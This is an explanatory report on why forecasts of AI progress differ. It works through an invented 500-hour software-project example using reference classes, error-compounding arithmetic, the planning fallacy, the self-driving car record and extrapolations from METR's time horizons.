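# Judging forecast disagreements about AI progress: is the engineering difficulty underestimated?

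## The skeptic, the researcher and what they disagree about

A forecast of AI progress states when, or with what probability, AI systems will reach a milestone, meaning a specified achievement. Such forecasts differ by decades and change over time. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the corresponding date was 2060. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human intellectual work) moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, though the site's criteria are less demanding than many definitions of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found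 that forecasts from every major method had shifted toward earlier dates, but that large disagreements remained.

Much of the disagreement is about engineering difficulty, the work between showing that something can be done and building a system that does it reliably in use. In this report, the skeptic stands for a forecaster who expects a milestone later because of how much of this work remains. The researcher stands for one who reasons from work close to the systems and expects the milestone sooner because of how fast people have been getting through it.

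### An invented case and a real one

In an invented example, a skeptic and a researcher each estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete a software project without human help and the client will accept it. The project would take a skilled engineer three months (about 500 hours). The skeptic says 11% and the researcher says 60%. Neither calls the event impossible or certain, so the outcome alone will not show which of them reasoned badly.

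The skeptic's forecast is 11% because long projects go wrong in many ways. The client changes the requirements, a mistake from the first week surfaces in the ninth, or the program passes its tests and still does the wrong thing. The researcher, who says 60%, remembers last year's list of such problems and how many no longer belong on it. The researcher may also have seen systems that nobody outside the company has seen. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders have trouble judging how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading laboratories.

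The more skeptical forecaster is sometimes the one who works at an AI laboratory. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed about whether AI systems will soon improve AI research so much that progress runs away. Erdil put the probability at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that serious planning was warranted under either one.

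Erdil's earlier views are even harder to place in a camp. He and Tamay Besiroglu gave Patel an interview in 2025, while they were launching a company to automate all work. The first part of the interview is headed with the claim that AGI will take another three decades. According to the episode description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they thought runaway AI improvement was implausible but expected the economy to double every year or two. Whether Erdil was a skeptic in 2025 therefore depends on which milestone is meant.

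### Three claims that pass for one

When people argue about whether AI "can do" an engineer's job, they often have different claims in mind:

- An AI system can do the task: somebody has seen it succeed, perhaps once, perhaps under test conditions.
- An AI system does the task reliably in use: it succeeds often enough, on work as it really arrives, that people can depend on it.
- The use of AI systems for the task changes the economy: the effect shows up in productivity, employment or wages.

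Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most tests of AI systems use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas a workplace task depends on other tasks and other people, and its goal may shift during the work. A system can therefore score very well on tests and still disappoint on a real assignment. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He grants that AI systems do impressive things, but argues from data on their use inside OpenAI and Google that they handle much shorter pieces of real work than test results suggest.

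Even dependable performance does not change an economy by itself. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record result for autonomous work in May 2026 will not on its own persuade companies to hand the work over. Electricity is the classic precedent. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues use this case to explain how a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. Forecast dates also depend heavily on the exact claim. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap reflects the extra time that deployment takes. Part of it is probably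 just an effect of wording, since answers in these surveys shift a great deal with how the question is phrased.

So a skeptic may be wrong about what a system can do and still be right about how long firms will take to rely on it. Even if a researcher is right that a system has finished a long project, they may be wrong to infer that engineers will soon be out of work. Researchers are tempted to assume wrongly that the work remaining after a demonstration will be easy, while skeptics are tempted to mistake slow adoption for proof that the system cannot do the job.

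The invented event tests something between capability and reliability. A client's acceptance is a stricter condition than a passing test score, but the event's literal wording requires only one accepted project, even if the same system failed at ninety-nine others. If the skeptic's 11% is the probability that AI systems will do such projects dependably, and the researcher's 60% is the probability that one of them will succeed at least once, then part of the gap between their forecasts comes from interpreting the event differently.

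Some disagreement would remain even if the misunderstanding were cleared up. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They cite no study for this observation, and language models drafted most of their text, which they then checked, but the example of Erdil and Kokotajlo fits it well enough. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, offer an explanation for the remaining disagreement. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that the two differ less over the technology than over how technological change works in general, including over what time frame it can be predicted and whether it tends to accelerate or level off. That seems right for their own question of whether AGI will transform society, but it is less convincing for an event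 with a deadline and a client. General outlook still influences the estimate there, but the two sides can also name facts that would change their estimates.

### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster can estimate the probability of the invented event in two ways. The first, called the outside view, is to set aside the event's details and look at how similar past cases turned out. The cases the forecaster treats as similar are the reference class. If people had announced twenty comparable feats of automation for a date two years off, and four had arrived on time, that would suggest a probability of about 20%. The second, called the inside view, is to start from the case itself and ask what a system must be able to do to complete a 500-hour project, which of those things it can do now, and how long the missing ones will take.

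Skeptics often begin with the outside view, which is what one should expect before looking at the specific evidence. Williams (2026) opens his case for doubt this way in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He argues that it would be extraordinary for the largest and fastest transformation in history to occur within a few years, and that because extraordinary things seldom happen, the evidence has to be very good. The weakness of this kind of argument is that it depends on the choice of reference class. Electrification suggests a wait of decades between a working technology and its effects, whereas ChatGPT, which had 100 million users two months after its launch, suggests that software spreads almost at once. Both are past cases of a general-purpose technology reaching its users, and the outside view gives no way to choose between them.

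Both the skeptic and the researcher can take either an inside or an outside view. The skeptic's list of things that go wrong in long projects is an inside view. The researcher who extends a trend line is partly taking an outside view, using the trend's earlier years as the reference class. They sometimes talk past each other because the skeptic is comparing AI with other technologies while the researcher is comparing it with AI a year ago.

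### Work divided by rate

Most of the dispute can be captured by a simple model in which the time until the milestone equals the work remaining divided by the rate at which people, and increasingly AI systems, get it done. The skeptic talks mostly about the work remaining, and the researcher mostly about the rate.

Suppose a milestone is estimated to need ten more years of work at today's rate. If the rate stays constant but the work turns out to be twice as hard, the milestone is twenty years away instead of ten. At a constant rate, any error in the estimated difficulty changes the estimated time remaining by the same proportion.

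Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. After *t* years it is 2^*t* times today's rate, and the work completed by year *T* equals (2^*T* − 1)/ln 2 years of work at today's rate. Setting this equal to 10 gives *T* = log2(1 + 10 ln 2), or about 3.0 years. For twenty years of work, *T* is about 3.9 years, so doubling the difficulty adds about eleven months.

| Work remaining, in years at today's rate | Constant rate | Rate doubles every two years | Rate doubles every year |
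|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 6.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 10.3 years | 6.1 years |

Suppose a researcher believes that ten years of work remain at today's pace, a skeptic believes that twenty remain, and the skeptic is right. If the pace doubles every year, as the researcher expects, but the skeptic assumes it stays constant, the skeptic's date is wrong by about sixteen years and the researcher's by less than one. The skeptic can therefore be right that others underestimate the difficulty and still be badly wrong about the date. Under steady doubling, misjudging the doubling time by a factor of two matters more than misjudging the amount of work by the same factor. With ten years of work left, a doubling time of two years instead of one moves the milestone from 3.0 years away to 4.3, while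 twice as much work would delay it by less than a year.

A skeptic can accept everything the researcher believes about the rate of progress and still expect the project to miss a short deadline. The invented event has two years to happen, counting from the end of 2026. At a constant rate, two years' worth of work gets done in that time; if the rate doubles every year, about 4.3 years' worth gets done. A skeptic who thinks ten years of work remain at the starting rate would, even with this doubling, expect the project to succeed only around the end of 2029. That skeptic would be right to give 2028 a low probability, but wrong to say that success is decades away.

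Some evidence suggests that the rate does rise. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the gain to the company's use of AI in its own research. A single increase of this size falls far short of a doubling every year. The scores also measure progress on tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on the messier work that worries the skeptic. METR acknowledges this limit, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

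The model's weak point is that it treats the amount of work and the rate of progress as independent, when the difficulty of the work may affect how fast the rate grows. If the rate rises because AI systems take over more and more of AI research, then whatever stops them from finishing long projects reliably may also stop them from taking over the research. Suppose that of the ten years of work, eight speed up as before and two stay at today's pace, and that the slow part has to come last. The milestone then arrives after about 4.7 years instead of 3.0. If the skeptic discovers ten more years of work, all of the slow kind, the wait grows by the full ten years, to 14.7. The effect of underestimating the work therefore depends on which kind of work was underestimated.

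Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on exactly this point. Kokotajlo expects that once AI systems have automated AI research, their present limitations, such as needing large amounts of data to learn, will "melt away" as progress speeds up, so that hardly any of the work stays slow. Erdil told Patel he doubts that better AI systems could keep drawing so much more progress from a fixed stock of computing power and data. METR's findings count a little against the strongest form of this doubt, since the rate has risen even though Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. The rate can evidently grow before systems are able to work alone. How far it can rise without such systems is unclear, and a long run of rising numbers does not guarantee that the rise will continue. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction, and Fisher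 and Severini recount how he went on to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

In late 2026 Kokotajlo is among the best-known defenders of the fast view, and Patel predicts AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Williams names the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the skeptics who accept that progress is rapid but doubt its speed and scale. AI researchers are split. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarizes an online survey of 103 of them from October 2026, in which 52.4% answered that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough and 22.3% that it already exists.

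## How outsiders estimate the difficulty that remains

Outsiders can see where today's systems fail and how long other technologies took to get from a first success to dependable use. Skeptics mostly estimate the remaining work from this kind of evidence. Some of the best-known estimates come from engineers who had to turn a demonstration into a product.

### The case as the skeptics make it

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the applications built with them. Methods may improve quickly, but an application improves only as fast as people can try it out in real conditions, which is slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess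 and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because losing a game does no harm, while self-driving cars have needed over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the resulting difference between what a system can do and what people can depend on it to do.

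They expect the same gap to hold back AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Much of an organization's knowledge is not written down, so an agent may have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each firm. Developers' own tests can also mislead them. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its accuracy in testing came from cases that doctors already suspected.

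This argument is about effects on society, so it bears more on when firms will rely on AI engineers than on the invented event. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply it even to AI that improves itself. They attach no probabilities to their forecasts. They also acknowledge, as a counterexample, that language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program.

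Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, measures the difficulty in "nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that each further nine takes as much work as the one before, and that a demonstration has only the first. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines, or one every 20 to 30 months.

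Karpathy's rule covers only how much work remains, not how fast it will get done. If a system needs two more nines and each would take two years at today's rate, the wait is four years if the rate stays constant but about 1.9 years if it doubles every year. Karpathy did not derive his own forecast of a decade from the rule. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about fifteen years of watching other people's predictions turn out wrong.

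The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, reasons from the history of other technologies. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software typically takes another twenty or more to reach mass use, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of deployment. His software example is Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969. Microsoft did not embrace Linux, Unix's free descendant, until 2012. Brooks chose such examples himself and did not count the programs that spread fast, so his figures are better read as an experienced person's sense of what is normal than as measurements.

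His explanation of the delay is more persuasive. In an interview excerpted in FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), he argues that people underestimate the "long tail" of the natural environment, the huge number of situations that are each rare but together common. A product has to handle these situations, while a demonstration can avoid them. Engineers who expect success say much the same. In a talk summarized in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'*, Sacha Arnoud of the driverless-taxi company Waymo said that turning a laboratory demonstration into a safe product takes ten times the technology, the team and the quality of testing.

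### Small error rates over long projects

The nines matter so much because errors accumulate. If a project has *n* independent steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole, then the project succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | Project of 100 steps | Project of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% |

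Suppose the invented 500-hour project offers one chance per hour to make a ruinous mistake. The skeptic's 11% then corresponds to one such mistake in about 230 hours, and the researcher's 60% to one in about 980. In this model, the error rates differ by a factor of a little over four, even though the forecasts sound far apart. That is less than the tenfold reduction in errors needed to add one nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

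The usual reply is that engineers make mistakes constantly and still finish projects, because they notice and fix them. If a system makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%.

This reply is correct, but the question then becomes which errors the system can catch. A crash is easy to detect, but a misread requirement may pass every test because the system wrote the tests from the same misreading. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, and the system finds and repairs four fifths of these errors through testing, but no test reveals the other fifth. The chance of finishing 500 steps without a hidden error is then 0.998^500, or about 37%, and more testing of the same kind will not raise it. A skeptic needs to show that many errors in long projects are hidden in this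 way, and a raw error rate is not evidence of that.

Assuming that steps are independent also tends to make the skeptic's case look stronger than it is, because errors cluster in harder projects. If half of all projects have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step projects succeed instead of 37%. The invented event also requires only one accepted project. A system with an 11% chance of success on any one project has about a 90% chance of at least one success in twenty, provided that the failures do not all share a cause.

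### Why plans run late

Research in psychology also gives skeptics a reason to distrust completion dates forecast by the people working on a project. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to make plans close to the best case, even when they know that similar projects usually ran late. Planners picture the steps to the finish and leave out the many possible interruptions because each one is unlikely, even though at least one will very likely happen.

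Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses, and also when they would finish if everything went as well as it could or as badly as it could. The average estimate was 33.9 days, with 27.4 days for the best case and 48.6 for the worst. The students actually took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their worst case, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. In a later experiment, the optimism disappeared when the experimenters had students recall earlier assignments and connect them to the current one.

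In the last experiment in the same paper, people who predicted when somebody else would finish drew more on past experience than people predicting for themselves, but they overestimated the time. An outsider who forecasts a laboratory's progress is in the same position. The paper's findings are a reason to move the researcher's date later, and also some reason to suspect that the skeptic's date is too late, although student assignments are very different from AI research.

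Reference-class forecasting uses the outside view to correct the planner's error. The forecaster picks a reference class of finished projects and collects how they turned out, for instance how much longer each took than its original estimate. The forecaster then places the new project in the middle of that distribution unless there is good evidence that it differs from the rest. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, developed the method for transport planning. If, hypothetically, half of past rail lines ran more than 40% over budget, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 40% to the estimate.

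Software projects often overrun their estimates, but mostly by moderate amounts. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys in 2003 and found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their estimated effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30–40%. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 information-technology projects in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six ran over its budget by 200% on average and over its schedule by almost 70%.

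In the invented example, suppose the researcher's plan has the system ready in the middle of 2028, eighteen months after the end of 2026. A slip of one third would delay it to the deadline at the end of 2028, and a slip of 70% would delay it to the middle of 2029. If the researcher's 60% rests on a plan, ordinary overruns are enough to justify a probability well below it. They don't come close to justifying a wait of decades, because a typical overrun turns two years into less than three.

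The correction for overruns does not apply to every forecast a researcher makes. A trend in what AI systems have achieved already includes the delays teams had along the way, so adding 30% for overruns would count those delays twice. The overrun figures also come mostly from kinds of projects that firms already knew how to carry out, so they are little help in estimating work that may need a discovery.

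### Self-driving cars

Skeptics cite self-driving cars more than any other case. Work on them began well before the companies now associated with them. By 1987, Ernst Dickmanns had a vehicle driving itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2007, DARPA, the American military research agency, held a competition in mock city traffic. Robot cars completed it, and many people concluded that such cars would soon be everywhere. Karpathy recalls a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo in about 2014.

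In 2016 Ford announced a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing by 2021. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that there would be over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. His standard is strict, since he does not call a service driverless if remote staff help the cars, but Tesla missed its dates by any standard. In October 2025 Musk promised 500 vehicles in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double the fleet there from about thirty.

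The work that remained for self-driving cars was mostly handling rare situations, and companies also needed people to help with them. When large parts of San Francisco lost power on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm the decision first. So many asked at once that the answers came late and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks also describes gig workers whom Waymo pays about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that once led the field, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and GM disbanded it in December 2024.

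In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the skeptics as "ultimately validated" by the authorities' decision to order robotaxis off the streets. Waymo's paid rides then grew from some 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. In November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, up from the five Brooks had counted in January. The company also reports fewer crashes per million miles in each year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

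The difficulties have not ended either. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo opened freeway rides in California in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. On November 5 three of its cars entered another closed construction zone. Six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving elsewhere too. The November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and service on ordinary streets continues. The economics are also unsettled. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides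 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, but also that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Federal regulators opened an investigation one day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The skeptics were therefore right about the promised dates, and for the reasons they gave. Those who took the failures of 2023 as a sign that the technology would stall were proved wrong within about two years. The length of the delay is open to dispute because it depends on the starting point. Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco came 35 years after Dickmanns' drive, 15 years after the DARPA race, and about eight years after Karpathy's ride.

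In Karpathy's interview, he and Patel debated how far the self-driving case applies to software. Patel objected that much of the time on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy questioned how much of that ability models provide without further work, though he granted that "bits are a million times easier" than the physical world. He also argued that failures are very harmful in production software too, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

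That last point is true of some software, but the engineering system in the invented event would have more time than a car to correct its mistakes. It can run its program, find the fault, undo a week of work and try again before the client sees anything, whereas a car has only seconds. This gives it a much better chance of catching errors, which by the arithmetic above can add an entire nine of reliability.

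### Which past cases count, and which obstacles fall together

The self-driving record can yield very different probabilities, depending on how its failures are counted. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the count, so the estimate after *s* successes in *n* cases is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For eighteen promises, all broken, the rule gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the next will be kept. But all eighteen were bets on the same technology in the same years, and if they count as a single failure, the rule gives 1/3.

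Other reference classes give estimates that differ more. If 60–80% of software projects overrun, 20–40% finish within their estimates. A forecaster might instead use earlier AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), because the same kind of research drives progress on the benchmarks and the project. Some benchmark results came much sooner than good forecasters expected. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. The invented project resembles other software projects because it is messy and has a client, and it resembles the benchmarks because it depends on the same kind of research. A skeptic who cites only late software projects assumes, without saying why, that the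 mess and the client matter more.

Similarly, two forecasters can agree on the chance of solving each obstacle on a list and still disagree about the chance of solving them all, because that depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose the skeptic in the invented example lists ten things that an AI system must still learn to do, such as keeping track of changed requirements or noticing its own early mistakes, and gives each an 80% chance of being solved by the end of 2028. If the ten are independent, the chance that all are solved is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which is the skeptic's forecast. If one general improvement would solve all ten, the chance is 80%. With two separate problems behind the list it is 64%, and with three it is 51%. If the researcher accepts the same 80% for each item, a forecast of 60% implies between two and three separate problems.

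Past cases support both views. Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks the attempt came far too early. The agent learned almost nothing by trial and error because it lacked the general grasp of text and images that language models later supplied. An outsider who listed its failures would have counted many obstacles where there was largely one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of the opposite mistake, which is to see one remaining step where there may be several. They suggest that learning from few examples may have no single solution that works in every setting. Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits their warning, since years of general improvement and a targeted fix did not solve it.

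## How researchers estimate progress from trends and inside knowledge

Researchers who expect a milestone soon usually argue from past trends rather than answer each obstacle a skeptic lists. They argue that AI systems have improved at a fairly regular pace for years, even though nobody could predict how each obstacle would be overcome. If that pace continues, a forecaster can estimate when a system will complete a 500-hour project without knowing how it will learn to keep track of changed requirements.

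The best-known evidence that AI progresses at a regular pace is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The time horizon therefore grew about ninetyfold in under three years.

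General improvements seem to explain most of the growth. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR attribute it mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their own mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Each of these improvements helps with many items on a skeptic's list. This is why the researcher thinks ten listed obstacles may amount to two or three separate problems.

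Researchers inside a laboratory also see models before the public does, and they know which failures a colleague is already fixing. A weakness that a skeptic documents in a public model may already be gone in its successor. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development) reports that METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public had seen. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the recent acceleration shows up only when those internal models are counted. Outsiders using the same methods without data on those models would have reached a different answer about whether progress had accelerated.

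### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times people with relevant expertise as they do a set of software and research tasks. It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a page by the AI trends research group Epoch AI. Models usually succeed on tasks that take a person a few minutes and usually fail on the longest ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

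The curve can be written as *P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. A 50% horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the model may finish them far faster. It covers only the kinds of task in METR's set, so it doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in two working days.

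METR estimates growth by plotting the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line, and fitting a line through them. The slope depends on the starting year. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

The slope also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were mostly the same. On the new set, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but the doubling time fell by about a fifth because the test changed.

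### From 16 hours to 500

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR could give only a lower bound for the 50% horizon because it had too few tasks that such a strong model would fail.

Reaching the invented project's 500 hours from 16 hours takes log2(500/16), or about 5.0, doublings, and reaching it from 3 hours 6 minutes takes about 7.3. The deadline at the end of 2028 is 33 months after the evaluation.

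| Doubling time | 500 hours at 50% success | 500 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 months (May 2027) | 21 months (December 2027) |
| 4 months | 20 months (November 2027) | 29 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 35 months (February 2029) | 51 months (June 2030) |

With a doubling time of four months, the trend reaches 500 hours before the deadline at both the 50% and 80% success rates. At seven months it misses the deadline at both, though by only two months at 50%. The slowest doubling time that meets the deadline is 6.6 months for 50% success and 4.5 months for 80%, so between those values only the 50% horizon arrives in time. If the doubling time is five months, for example, the 50% horizon reaches 500 hours in April 2028 and the 80% horizon about a year later, after the deadline. A researcher and a skeptic could therefore accept the same chart and starting point but disagree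 about the deadline, because one trusts the trend since 2019 and the other the trend since 2024.

Neither the 50% nor the 80% success rate quite fits the invented event, which requires only one accepted project. If clients gave an AI system many such projects, a 20% success rate would probably be enough. The 80% horizon is about 2.4 doublings below the 50% horizon and, because the curve is symmetrical, the 20% horizon is the same distance above it. The 20% horizon would then need only 2.6 more doublings to reach 500 hours, which would happen by September 2027 even if each doubling took seven months.

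This calculation supports the researcher less strongly than it seems to, because the curve also implies things that can't be checked. Taken literally, the curve gives Claude Mythos Preview about a 5% chance of completing a 500-hour task in March 2026. METR had no tasks close to that length, so its data could not confirm or refute this. A small error in the curve's shape also matters most at the low-probability end. The calculation is better used to show how much the event's wording matters than to produce a date.

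The starting point is uncertain too. Lee reports that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement is extremely noisy, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artifact.

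### Whether the fast trend will last

The most specific reason to expect a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Since 2024 AI companies have greatly increased the computing power they use for it. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this amount was catching up with the amount used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Once it has caught up, it can no longer grow faster than the total. On this argument, the acceleration is a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

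*METR time horizons now 10x year* makes a similar forecast. Its summary estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It still treats the current pace as a sign that AGI may be only about three years away.

There is some evidence that the gains are concentrated where companies have trained hardest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three measures of capability but not in a fourth, which was based on the coding test WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a change in the fourth measure because it had only about a year of data from before the new training methods.

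A slowdown would not necessarily make the skeptic's date right. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that. The 50% horizon still reaches 500 hours in July 2028, because more than two of the five doublings happen before growth slows. The 80% horizon doesn't get there until late 2029.

The statistician William Fithian found a different problem, with the time-horizon scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes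 to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

This weakens the early part of the recent trend, because much of the growth after GPT-4 fell within the easy stretch. The later part is less affected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past that stretch with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months. Two models with wide error margins are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that growth slowed once the scale became harder. We don't know how the scale behaves between 16 and 500 hours.

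### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are less messy than an engineer's job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists limitations that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task automatically, no task involves working with other autonomous agents, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. METR rated how messy its tasks were, and in its 2025 results no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

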